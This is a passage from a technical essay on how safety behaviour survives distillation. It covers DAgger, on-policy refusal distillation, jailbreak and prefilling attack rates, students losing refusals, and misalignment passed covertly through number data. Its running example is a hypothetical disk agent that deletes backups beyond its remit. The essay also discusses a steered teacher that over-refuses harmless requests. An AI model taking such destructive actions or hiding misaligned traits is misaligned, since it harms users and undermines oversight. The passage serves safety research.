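Grupen and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more varied positions. They let the value output choose some of the moves in self-play, which led to different positions and made the two outputs agree more often. They also added rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, choosing the copy whose predicted value differed most from the original's. Together, these changes cut the average value error by up to 55%. A server has no such symmetries, so a developer would have to create unusual situations some other way.

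Scoring every action in familiar situations does not solve this problem either. Ruoss and colleagues trained a 9-million-parameter student to predict move values, using Stockfish's scores for every legal move in each training position. When they tested it on Fischer random chess, which uses the normal rules but shuffles the pieces' starting positions, its Elo rating fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Which actions need a score, and from what evidence

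Any command the student could issue in use has to be covered by its training or blocked when it acts. The chess student failed because some moves were neither covered nor blocked. A developer might reasonably skip measuring a value for the command that prints the date, but only if something else keeps that command's untested score from being the highest.

The scores for the dangerous actions should come from their consequences, not only from a penalty for being unfamiliar. For the backups, a test could delete them on a copy of the server, simulate a disk failure some weeks later and measure what the company could no longer recover. A short test would miss the harm, because deleting backups looks like a successful cleanup until somebody needs them. The test also has to include servers with different layouts and half-finished cleanups, since a value measured on one server may be wrong on another.

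A language model can write far more commands than anyone could test in this way. It makes sense to start with the untested commands that the student scores highest, because it is most likely to choose them and their scores are most likely to be too high. For the rest, a developer can use a conservative penalty or require approval from an administrator. Recording the number of tests beside each score would show whether a low score came from a disaster seen in testing or only from the penalty.

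## Whether the student is trained where the danger arises

Suppose the disk agent has cleared the cache and compressed the logs, but the disk is still full. Deleting the backups is now the quickest way to free space. A careful teacher seldom reaches this point, because it notices the problem earlier and asks an administrator for more storage. Its records may hold thousands of scores for deleting backups, but almost all come from disks where clearing the cache was enough. A less careful student will reach this point more often, with little training on what to do there.

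### How small errors compound

One mistake can take a cloned student into situations the teacher never met, where its error rate may be much higher. In the worst case, a student that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on familiar ground gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

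where the approximation holds when $\varepsilon H$ is small. With an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000, this is 0.5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and 48 in a task of 1,000. A student that recovered from each mistake at once would average 0.01 and 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems in which the gap between the student's performance and the teacher's grows with the square of the task's length, as the worst-case bound for cloning allows. They also show why more demonstrations may not help. In a racing game on a track that floats in space, a student trained on a person's laps kept falling off however many laps it had seen, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the student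 had no demonstrations of what to do when pressed against one, and it often got stuck there.

Their remedy, DAgger, works in rounds:

1. The teacher performs the task, and a first student trains on the record.
2. The student performs the task. The teacher may take some of the actions in early rounds, when the student is still poor.
3. The teacher labels every situation in the new runs with the action it would have taken there.
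4. The trainer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4, the trainer keeps the student that does best on validation runs.

After 15 rounds, the racing student never fell off the track. Each image was still labeled with a single steering position, so the improvement came from the situations the student was trained on.

The training loss helps explain why this could also teach avoidance. A hard label pushes against deletion in proportion to the probability the student gives deletion, so the push is tiny in a routine cleanup where that probability is 0.0003. On the full disk, the same student might give deletion a probability of 0.4. If the teacher's label there is "ask an administrator", the push is more than 1,000 times as strong. A soft label would push about equally hard, because the teacher's probability for deletion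 is close to zero. Well-chosen situations can therefore teach some of the avoidance that soft labels are supposed to teach.

DAgger helps less when mistakes are permanent. Once a server's backups have been deleted, the teacher's labels can't teach the student to restore them, so the useful labels come from just before the deletion.

### Changing only who acts during training

*Distilling Policy Distillation* isolates the effect of the situations a student is trained on. In 1,000 random grid worlds, every student learned from the teacher's full probabilities with the same cross-entropy loss. The students differed only in whether the teacher, the student itself or a random policy chose the moves during data collection.

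On average, the student needed about a third as many training steps to match the teacher's reward when it chose the moves itself as when the teacher chose them, and about a tenth as many as when the moves were random. Choosing its own moves also brought its probabilities closer to the teacher's, both on its own runs and across the whole grid. Letting the teacher choose gave a closer match only on the teacher's own runs.

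The advantage disappeared as the teacher's behaviour became more random. A nearly deterministic teacher visits few situations, even if it learned what to do in many others. A teacher that reliably avoids danger also visits few situations, so its own runs are a poor source of data on situations where danger arises. However, these students learned each grid square separately, whereas a neural network might carry some avoidance over from familiar situations to new ones.

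Student-driven training also has a mathematical weakness. Each update brings the student closer to the teacher in the situations it has just visited, but does not account for how the update changes which situations the student visits next. The paper proves that such updates do not follow the gradient of any loss, and that they can cycle forever when combined with a reward for the task. Adding a penalty for moving into situations where the student matches its teacher poorly removes the problem. The penalty would also discourage a disk agent from entering servers on which it had not yet learned the teacher's behaviour.

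### Letting the teacher take over

A student driving a real car can't be allowed to crash in order to learn what to avoid. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which adds a second network that predicts when the student's steering will differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount. When this network predicts a large difference, the teacher drives, and only those situations enter the training set.

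The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the teacher. A student trained only on the teacher's driving drove perfectly on the test tracks when the second network could hand control to the teacher, which drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the student drove perfectly without the teacher's help. Ordinary DAgger improved the student more slowly with the same number of training examples and the same kind of label, so choosing the difficult situations seems to have helped.

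The second network predicts disagreement between the student and the teacher rather than danger. Zhang and Cho's measure ignored the brake, so a student that was steering correctly but about to hit the car ahead because it hadn't braked would not have triggered a handover. A similar monitor on the disk agent could trigger a handover when the student and teacher differ only on whether to clear the cache or compress the logs, even though both are harmless. Early handovers also leave fewer examples from deep inside a dangerous situation.

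### Manufacturing near-collisions

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a student at Waymo, the self-driving car company, on about 60 days of human driving that included no collisions. To create dangerous situations, they shifted the car's recorded position by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the new paths hit other cars or left the road.

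They then added penalties to the training loss for predicted positions that overlapped another vehicle or were off the road. These penalties would have had little effect on the original data once the student's predicted paths were close to those of the human drivers, who never crashed.

Bansal and colleagues added the changes one at a time and tested each student in 20 simulated variations of each scenario.

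| Training | Collisions with a parked car | Recovery from a bad starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | About half | Never |
| Shifted paths added | About half | Half |
| Penalties added | About half | Half |
| Penalties, with half the weight on imitation | About half | Always |
| Penalties, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | 10% | Always |

Training in new situations without new penalties (second row) taught the student to recover in half the cases but did not noticeably reduce collisions. Adding penalties was not enough either while imitation kept its full weight, perhaps because some of the shifted paths the student imitated ended in collisions. The student that did best against the parked car was sometimes too aggressive behind a slow car, where it grazed the edge of the road in two of the 20 variations.

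The student in the last row drove far better than the student in the first row, but it predicted the human's path less accurately on 10,000 examples of human driving. Anyone choosing between the two by standard tests would have picked the worse driver.

### On-policy distillation in language models

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a student that begins a harmful answer soon reaches a context that no record of refusals contains. On-policy distillation includes such contexts in training because the teacher scores text the student has written. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models trained with this method.

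In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to refusals. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction, to refuse for harmful requests and to help for harmless ones. The student answers without the instruction, and the loss compares the two models' full probability distributions at every token of the student's answer.

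The main comparison is with ThinkSafe, where the model writes refusals under a similar instruction, a filter removes the unsafe ones, and the student trains on the remaining text with hard labels. The table gives average percentages over three tests with harmful requests and two with harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, fixed text | Harmful answers, own text | Harmless requests refused, fixed text | Harmless requests refused, own text |
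|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

Training on the student's own text gave fewer harmful answers in four of the five models and fewer needless refusals in four. It also preserved reasoning better, by about three percentage points on average. Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to on-policy training. But their method also replaced hard labels with full probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. That would have required a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities over fixed text.

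*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the situations a student is trained in. Students learned to match the predictions of a teacher whose pretraining had included safety data, either on text they wrote themselves or on text the teacher wrote. After further training on school mathematics problems, the student trained on its own text kept its resistance to attacks better. The one trained on the teacher's text could end up less robust than a model with ordinary safety training and no such teacher.

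A prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and makes the model continue, tests this directly. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the attack succeeded in 14.3% of attempts after training on fixed text and 3.6% after on-policy training. On two of the Qwen models, it never succeeded after on-policy training. But on three of the five models, the on-policy student did worse than the fixed-text one against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the request until it works.

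The average success rate of jailbreaks can also be low even when many harmful requests remain exploitable. On Qwen3-8B, a set of jailbreaks written by people had an average success rate of 1.4% after training on fixed text and 0.7% after on-policy training. But after on-policy training, at least one of the jailbreaks still worked for 61.6% of the harmful requests, down from 90.6%.

### A teacher that refuses almost everything

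Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, built a cruder teacher by finding a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and adding it at every token. This teacher refused 95% to 100% of harmless instructions, including a question about who Larry Page is.

The student gave eight answers to each of 100 harmful requests. The loss was a reverse KL restricted to 50 tokens that the added direction made more likely, such as "sorry" and "illegal". Here are its results, in percent, beside those of the best rival, which in each case had learned from a much larger fixed dataset.

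| Model | Attack success, before | Attack success, best rival | Attack success, SafeSteer | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The student learned to refuse more harmful requests without learning to refuse nearly everything else, as its teacher did. One likely reason is that it never trained on harmless requests, where the teacher's judgement was worst. The restriction to 50 tokens may also have helped. Li and colleagues tested a version without that restriction, but they reported its effect on mathematics and coding, not on needless refusals.

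The 50 tokens are mostly words used in refusing, so the loss made little direct use of the teacher's low scores for harmful words. Those words could become less likely just because refusals became more likely. SafeSteer is evidence that a student can learn to refuse from its own text, but weak evidence that the student needs the teacher's full scores to do so. Its mixed results against the rival methods also don't isolate the effect of on-policy training, because the teachers, losses and amounts of data all differed.

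### When the teacher has to judge unfamiliar situations

On-policy training assumes that the teacher's scores are good even on text the teacher would not have written. *O²PD* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. Working alone, the teacher solved 85.8% and the student 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it continued from the student's partial solutions, and it fell further as those partial solutions got longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline when the student's solution was leading to a wrong answer.

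The same thing can happen with refusals. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that once the student's text has gone wrong, the teacher's later guidance collapses. Fu and colleagues found that their teacher differed most from the untrained model in the first ten tokens of an answer and much less after about 30. They take this to mean that the model decides early whether to refuse. But the difference may also shrink because a teacher that has read 30 tokens of a harmful answer continues it much as the student would, rather than refusing.

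A stronger instruction to the teacher made the student much less likely to give harmful answers, but more likely to refuse harmless requests. Fu and colleagues measured an instruction's strength by how often it turned an unsafe answer from the frozen copy into a safe one. When the instruction did so 11% of the time, the trained Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful answers to 73% of requests on one test, compared with 5% when the instruction did so 77.5% of the time. Refusals of harmless requests on another test rose from 0.3% to 23.5%.

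One response is to stop using the teacher where it becomes unreliable. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole answer when the student succeeds and only on the beginning when it fails. That makes sense for mathematics, but for a disk agent it could exclude from training the half-finished cleanups in which the agent is most likely to delete something it shouldn't. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead trains the teacher on the student's partial answers before distillation. Song and Zheng describe a variant that repeats this training as the student changes. Both need a reliable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which is easier for mathematics problems than for deleted backups.

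### Reaching the danger safely

A harmful answer that a student writes during training doesn't have to reach anyone, and the racing game put the kart back on the track after each fall. To explore safely, a disk agent would need a copy of the server with no working connection to other teams' volumes.

Even in a safe copy, the student may rarely meet dangerous situations. If the full disk with no easy remedy arises once in 10,000 runs, then 40,000 training runs will include it about four times. The refusal studies avoided this problem because the researchers chose the harmful requests and the student wrote only the answers. A developer could likewise start many runs with the cache empty, the logs compressed and the disk still full. These runs cover only the dangers the developer thinks of, so it is worth keeping some runs without this setup, in which the student may reach other dangers through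 its own actions.

Where no realistic copy exists, a trainer can intercept each command before it runs and have the teacher score it. The student gets a correction when it tries to delete the backups, and the backups survive. But it gets no practice in responding to a deletion, such as noticing that the backups are missing and telling someone before the next disk fails.

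## Whether distilled language models keep their teachers' refusals

On-policy distillation requires a teacher that can score whatever the student writes. Many developers have only a file of the teacher's answers, and a student trained on that file may or may not refuse the harmful requests its teacher refuses.

Refusals should be easier to copy than the disk agent's avoidance. Leaving the backups alone produces no record, whereas a refusal is text that the teacher writes, so even a hard label can show it. Yet in several studies, distilled students answered more harmful requests than their teachers did, and more than they themselves had answered before distillation. There are three possible explanations:

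- The training data contained no refusals. A teacher that only answers questions about medicine or programming never shows the student what it would decline.
- Training erased the student's own caution. Most students have already had safety training, and further training on almost anything can weaken it.
- The signal failed to carry the rejection. The teacher did refuse, but its labels didn't show the student why, or how close it came to answering.

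Adding refusals to the data would test the first explanation. To test the second, researchers can compare the student before and after distillation, and compare it with a student trained on answers that didn't come from the teacher. To test the third, they can keep the same prompts and change the kind of label, or use two teachers that differ only in what they reject.

### Training on 28,000 harmful prompts

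*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make students safer. The researchers sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller models on its answers. They used the answers as hard labels because o1-mini's probabilities aren't available. They trained the students with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

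The researchers then gave each student about 3,150 other harmful prompts, and GPT-4o judged the answers. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. The students' rates, in percent, are below.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

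Training on a safer model's answers made Gemma about four times as likely to give unsafe answers. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted across several training runs and were statistically significant. Llama's increase was not statistically significant, but it gave fewer safe answers because more of its answers were unintelligible or irrelevant. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA produced a similar rate of unsafe answers, 19.8%. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

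A lack of refusals can't explain this, because another language model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as borderline. Borderline answers are safe but close to harmful material, such as a discussion of controversial history or a careful response to a dangerous role-play. When Zhang and colleagues trained the students on simple refusals only, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before training, and Gemma's increase shrank by more than half. The smaller dataset also meant less training, which alone would not have made two models safer.

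Hard labels can therefore pass on refusals if the examples are clear enough. When the teacher gives a borderline answer to a sensitive request, the student sees the answer but not the probability the teacher gave to refusing. A soft label on the first few words would include that probability. Hard labels may therefore fail to convey the teacher's tendency to refuse in such cases, but the experiment had no soft labels to test this.

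Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals mainly to forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases earlier learning. As evidence, they report that all three students got worse at school mathematics problems, with Llama's accuracy falling from 70% to 63%. But after training on simple refusals only, accuracy stayed down while Llama and Qwen became safer, so forgetting mathematics and losing refusals are at least partly separate. Forgetting is a more likely explanation for Gemma, which started out nearly as safe as the teacher and became less safe even when every training example was a simple refusal.

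Some of the increase may only reflect better language skills. The test included Swahili and Javanese, but the training prompts did not. In these languages, Qwen gave fewer unintelligible or irrelevant answers after training and more unsafe ones. A model that can't write Swahili gives few harmful answers in it, even if it hasn't learned to refuse. Llama became slightly safer in both languages, so it seems to have applied refusals it had learned in other languages.

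### Training on harmless data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on about 11,400 everyday instructions, none of them harmful requests. These students had already had safety training, and each learned from a larger model in the same family. The loss gave equal weight to hard labels from the dataset's own answers and to the teacher's soft labels. For comparison, the researchers also trained students on the dataset's answers alone.

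The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student complied with on two standard tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. All these students trained in chat format, which uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the model's.

| Student and test | Before training | Dataset's answers only | With soft labels, forward KL | With soft labels, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 26.6 |
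| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 40.0 |

Students trained on the dataset's answers without a teacher became more compliant in all six rows. In three of those rows, they were slightly worse than students distilled with the usual forward KL. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can erase a student's own safety training. Including refusals in the data might have prevented the loss, but the study didn't try that.

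Budathoki and colleagues measured the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. After distillation in chat format, its cosine similarity to the original direction was between 0.53 and 0.75, where 1 would mean no change. After distillation on the same data without the chat markers, the similarity was at least 0.97. Students trained without the markers usually kept more of their refusals but learned the task less well. Llama's direction also hardly changed without the markers, but its compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench still rose to 29.8%.

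Some students may have copied teachers that had already stopped refusing many requests. In one set of results, the teachers are described as fine-tuned, and the Qwen teacher complied with 38.8% of requests on SORRY-Bench, close to its student's 41.0%. In a separate test, fine-tuning the larger Gemma model on the same data in chat format raised its compliance rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the Gemma teacher had this training, its student, at 51.4%, may have copied it fairly closely. The Llama student's 39.8% on HarmBench can't be a close copy, because the larger Llama model complied with only 15.7% of requests even after fine-tuning.

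The researchers also gave the teacher and the student different formats. When the Gemma student used chat format and its teacher didn't, the student's compliance on SORRY-Bench was only 18.3%, although half its loss still came from the dataset's answers in chat format. Training on those answers alone had led to 53.2% compliance. The teacher's soft labels may have preserved the student's refusals. But the study doesn't report how well this student learned its task, so it may just have changed less during training.

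### Whether fuller labels lose more refusals

If soft labels carry a teacher's rejections, students trained on them should keep more refusals than students trained on text alone. Zhang and colleagues report the opposite finding from *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous paper submitted to ICLR 2026. By their account, training on answers, soft labels or logits can each make a student less safe, and the loss of safety is about 50% greater with logits than with answers. The result is known only through their summary, which doesn't identify the models or the training data, or make clear whether the 50% is a relative increase.

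The summary mentions two causes: distilled students became less certain about individual tokens in safety tests, and the meaning of their answers drifted. A third cause is possible if the training data were harmless. Full scores on harmless prompts change the student more than hard labels do, but they contain little direct information about how the teacher would respond to a harmful request.

The comparison by Budathoki and colleagues only partly supports the reported result. Adding soft labels with forward KL made the Llama and Gemma students refuse less often on HarmBench, but not the Qwen student. The comparison also changed both the kind of label and the source of the answers, since the hard labels came from the dataset rather than the teacher.

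A student trained on a teacher's full scores can also copy the teacher's faults more closely. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students pick up a disproportionate share of their teachers' errors, and that this imbalance grows as they rely more on the teacher's signal. If a teacher answers some harmful requests, its student might pick up that weakness more readily than the teacher's refusals.

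Full probabilities don't always weaken refusals. In the on-policy experiments, students became safer when they trained on the teacher's full probabilities for their own answers to harmful requests. The choice of loss also matters. In all six rows of the table above, students trained with reverse KL lost fewer refusals than those trained with forward KL, and they learned the task at least as well. This may be simply because reverse KL changed the students less. It also puts extra pressure on unlikely answers, but this training data contained no harmful requests to which that pressure could apply.

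### A medical model that learned to answer everything

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) simulated an attacker who copies a medical model through its public interface. They asked Meditron-7B 48,000 harmless medical questions and trained LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, at an estimated cost of $12. They then tested teacher and student on 50 harmful medical prompts they had written and 5,000 generated by another model, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers.

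| Unsafe answers (%) | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 written prompts | 66 | 46 | 86 |
| 5,000 generated prompts | 48.9 | 47.7 | 65.3 |

Jahan and Sun conclude that the student acquired the teacher's medical skill but not its safety. The claim about skill is doubtful because, by their main measure of similarity, the student's answers to harmless questions became less like the teacher's after training, falling from 0.50 to 0.42. By a second measure, they became slightly more similar, rising from 0.32 to 0.35.

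The teacher was also a poor source of refusals. It gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the written prompts, although by another measure it declined to answer 86% of them. If both figures are right, at least 52% of its replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe answers. A reply that warns the user and then supplies the dangerous information would count as both.

The student's training data had no refusals, and the student lost caution, so the result fits the first two explanations equally well. Adding refusals to the data would have tested the first, and training on medical answers from another source would have tested the second. Training on just 1,000 answers from one medical dataset raised the student's rate of unsafe answers on the written prompts from 46% to 68%, which suggests that it quickly learned to answer whatever it was asked. The rate was 76% with 5,000 answers from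 the full collection and 86% with 10,000, though the last increase is only five more unsafe answers on a test of 50 prompts.

### Two teachers with different attitudes to harm

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came close to a test with two teachers that differ only in what they reject. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, using opposite endings for each version. One learned to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal, and the other learned to avoid it. The two were about equally capable.

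Both versions and the original model then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained students on the correct answers. This data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then tested the students on ManagerBench, in which an agent must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians.

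The table gives the percentage of such scenarios in which each model avoided the harm. In the last two rows, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored them.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the teacher's text | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on the teacher's text | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
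| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the teacher's scores | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on the teacher's scores | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

Students picked up their teacher's attitude to harm from hard labels on unrelated questions, and also from scores alone. Losing their own safety training can't explain the differences between students, because students built from the same model had the same starting point, questions and training procedure. The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions in their answers. Leaving those positions out of the loss cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, whose Granite students hardly differed.

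*Imprinting* contains much less evidence about refusals. Neither the students nor their teachers showed a consistent pattern on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench. All three Qwen teachers complied with about 5% of HarmBench requests, so the students had no difference in refusals to learn. An experiment with two teachers that refuse at different rates is still needed.

Tang and Yen also tried to make the students safer after distillation. They used prompts from a safety dataset for ordinary fine-tuning on hard labels and for DPO on pairs of answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that students of the original teacher complied with.

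| Student and test | No further training | Fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 21.0 | 60.0 | 7.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, HarmBench | 9.0 | 64.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SORRY-Bench | 48.9 | 76.6 | 30.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, SORRY-Bench | 24.6 | 80.2 | 10.2 |

Fine-tuning on safety data made the students far less safe, as it did in the experiment with o1-mini's answers. DPO, which used comparisons that labelled some answers as worse, made them safer. This supports the view that bad actions must be labelled as bad, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of labelling. Fine-tuning also did broader damage that DPO avoided, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a knowledge test from 55% to 42%.

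DPO didn't remove what the students had learned from their teachers about harm. After DPO, the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 39% of the ManagerBench scenarios, compared with 52% for the student of the original teacher. A student can refuse nearly all harmful requests and still be more likely than another student to accept harm to reach a goal. For the disk agent, how readily it accepts harm matters more than whether it refuses harmful requests, because nobody asks it to delete the backups.

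### What laboratories have said about unauthorised distillation

In 2026, AI companies and the US government argued that models distilled without permission are dangerous because they lack the original models' safeguards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said that models built this way "are unlikely to retain those safeguards".

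The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, went further in its *Issue Brief* (2026), published the same day. It said that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but have learned "little, if any" of their source models' safety training. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a US congressional committee that safeguards are often lost when developers copy capabilities through distillation, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

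None of these statements came with test results. Anthropic's internet addresses, account details and patterns of use support the claim about who collected the answers, but Anthropic gives no refusal rates for the models trained on them. The Frontier Model Forum cites no experiment for its claim about safety training. The passage of OpenAI's letter that Defense One (2026) quotes is about DeepSeek's attempts to distil American models, not how the resulting models behave.

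The companies also have a commercial interest in the claim, because they sell access to the models that their rivals are copying. Their terms of service restrict such copying. Anthropic uses the same announcement to argue for controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which would slow its competitors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, places the accusations in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

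The claim is still plausible. According to Anthropic, the three laboratories mostly wanted examples of reasoning, coding and tool use, so their data probably contained few refusals. Experiments suggest that a student trained on harmless data gains no refusals from its teacher and may lose some of its own. DeepSeek may be a partial exception, because it also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Grades can mark an answer as bad, which ordinary coding examples don't do, but they would mark harmful answers as bad only if the criteria covered safety.

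A student can lose its teacher's refusals whether or not the teacher's owner permits the distillation. Budathoki and colleagues found the same loss with openly available models and an ordinary public dataset, and the companies that object to unauthorised distillation also distil their own models to make cheaper versions. However, a model's owner can use its full probabilities and original safety data, while an outsider usually has only its answers. Either can add safety training afterwards.

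A White House memo of April 2026 claimed that distillation allows foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. The experiments described here concern refusals that disappear unintentionally, so they are not evidence of deliberate removal. To show that unauthorised distillation made a particular model less safe, an investigator would need to compare it with a version trained in the same way but without the copied answers. Outsiders can measure how often the finished model refuses, but only the laboratory that built it could supply the version needed for comparison.

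## Whether traits pass to the student without any example

Tang and Yen's students learned a teacher's attitude to harm from its answers to science and reasoning questions. Traits can also pass to a student through data that contain no words.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept 10,000 answers containing only digits, spaces and punctuation, and trained a second copy, the student, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction caused no such shift. Cloud and colleagues use the term subliminal learning for a student acquiring a trait from data that have no meaningful connection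 with it.

Harmful traits can pass in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes the model express malicious views on unrelated subjects. Students trained on numbers this teacher generated gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, even though the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

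The numbers don't seem to contain a message that a model can read. When Cloud and colleagues put the same lists in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of its training data, the model didn't reliably choose the teacher's animal more often. Students built on a different base model usually didn't pick up the preference either. Among the GPT models, the only exception was the pair GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

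If avoidance also passes this way, a student could pick up a teacher's care or carelessness with backups from text that never mentions backups.

### The gradient argument

Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step, $\varepsilon\Delta_T$, towards some trait. On any input $x$, its outputs change by about $\varepsilon J(x)\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ lists how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student then takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Up to a positive constant, this step is

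$$\Delta_S\approx\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\approx\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_x\big[\|J(x)\Delta_T\|^2\big]\ge 0$$

Whatever the inputs are about, the student's step points partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. If the teacher's step reduced some loss, such as one that is lower when the model praises owls, the student's step also reduces it, unless the two steps are at right angles. Cloud and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy on the teacher's full probabilities.

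The formula also shows when little of a trait will pass to the student. The term $J(x)\Delta_T$ is the change that the new trait makes to the teacher's outputs on the student's training text. If learning to protect backups leaves a teacher's outputs on weather reports unchanged, a student gains no caution from copying those outputs. If the two models start from different parameters, the student's step mostly reflects the difference between the starting models. The trait adds only a small term to that step, and the term is not guaranteed to move the student toward the trait.

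The theorem covers one small training step on the teacher's full probabilities, but the language-model experiments used many steps on filtered samples. Sampling leaves the average step unchanged but adds noise, so a student trained on samples should need more examples than one trained on the full probabilities.

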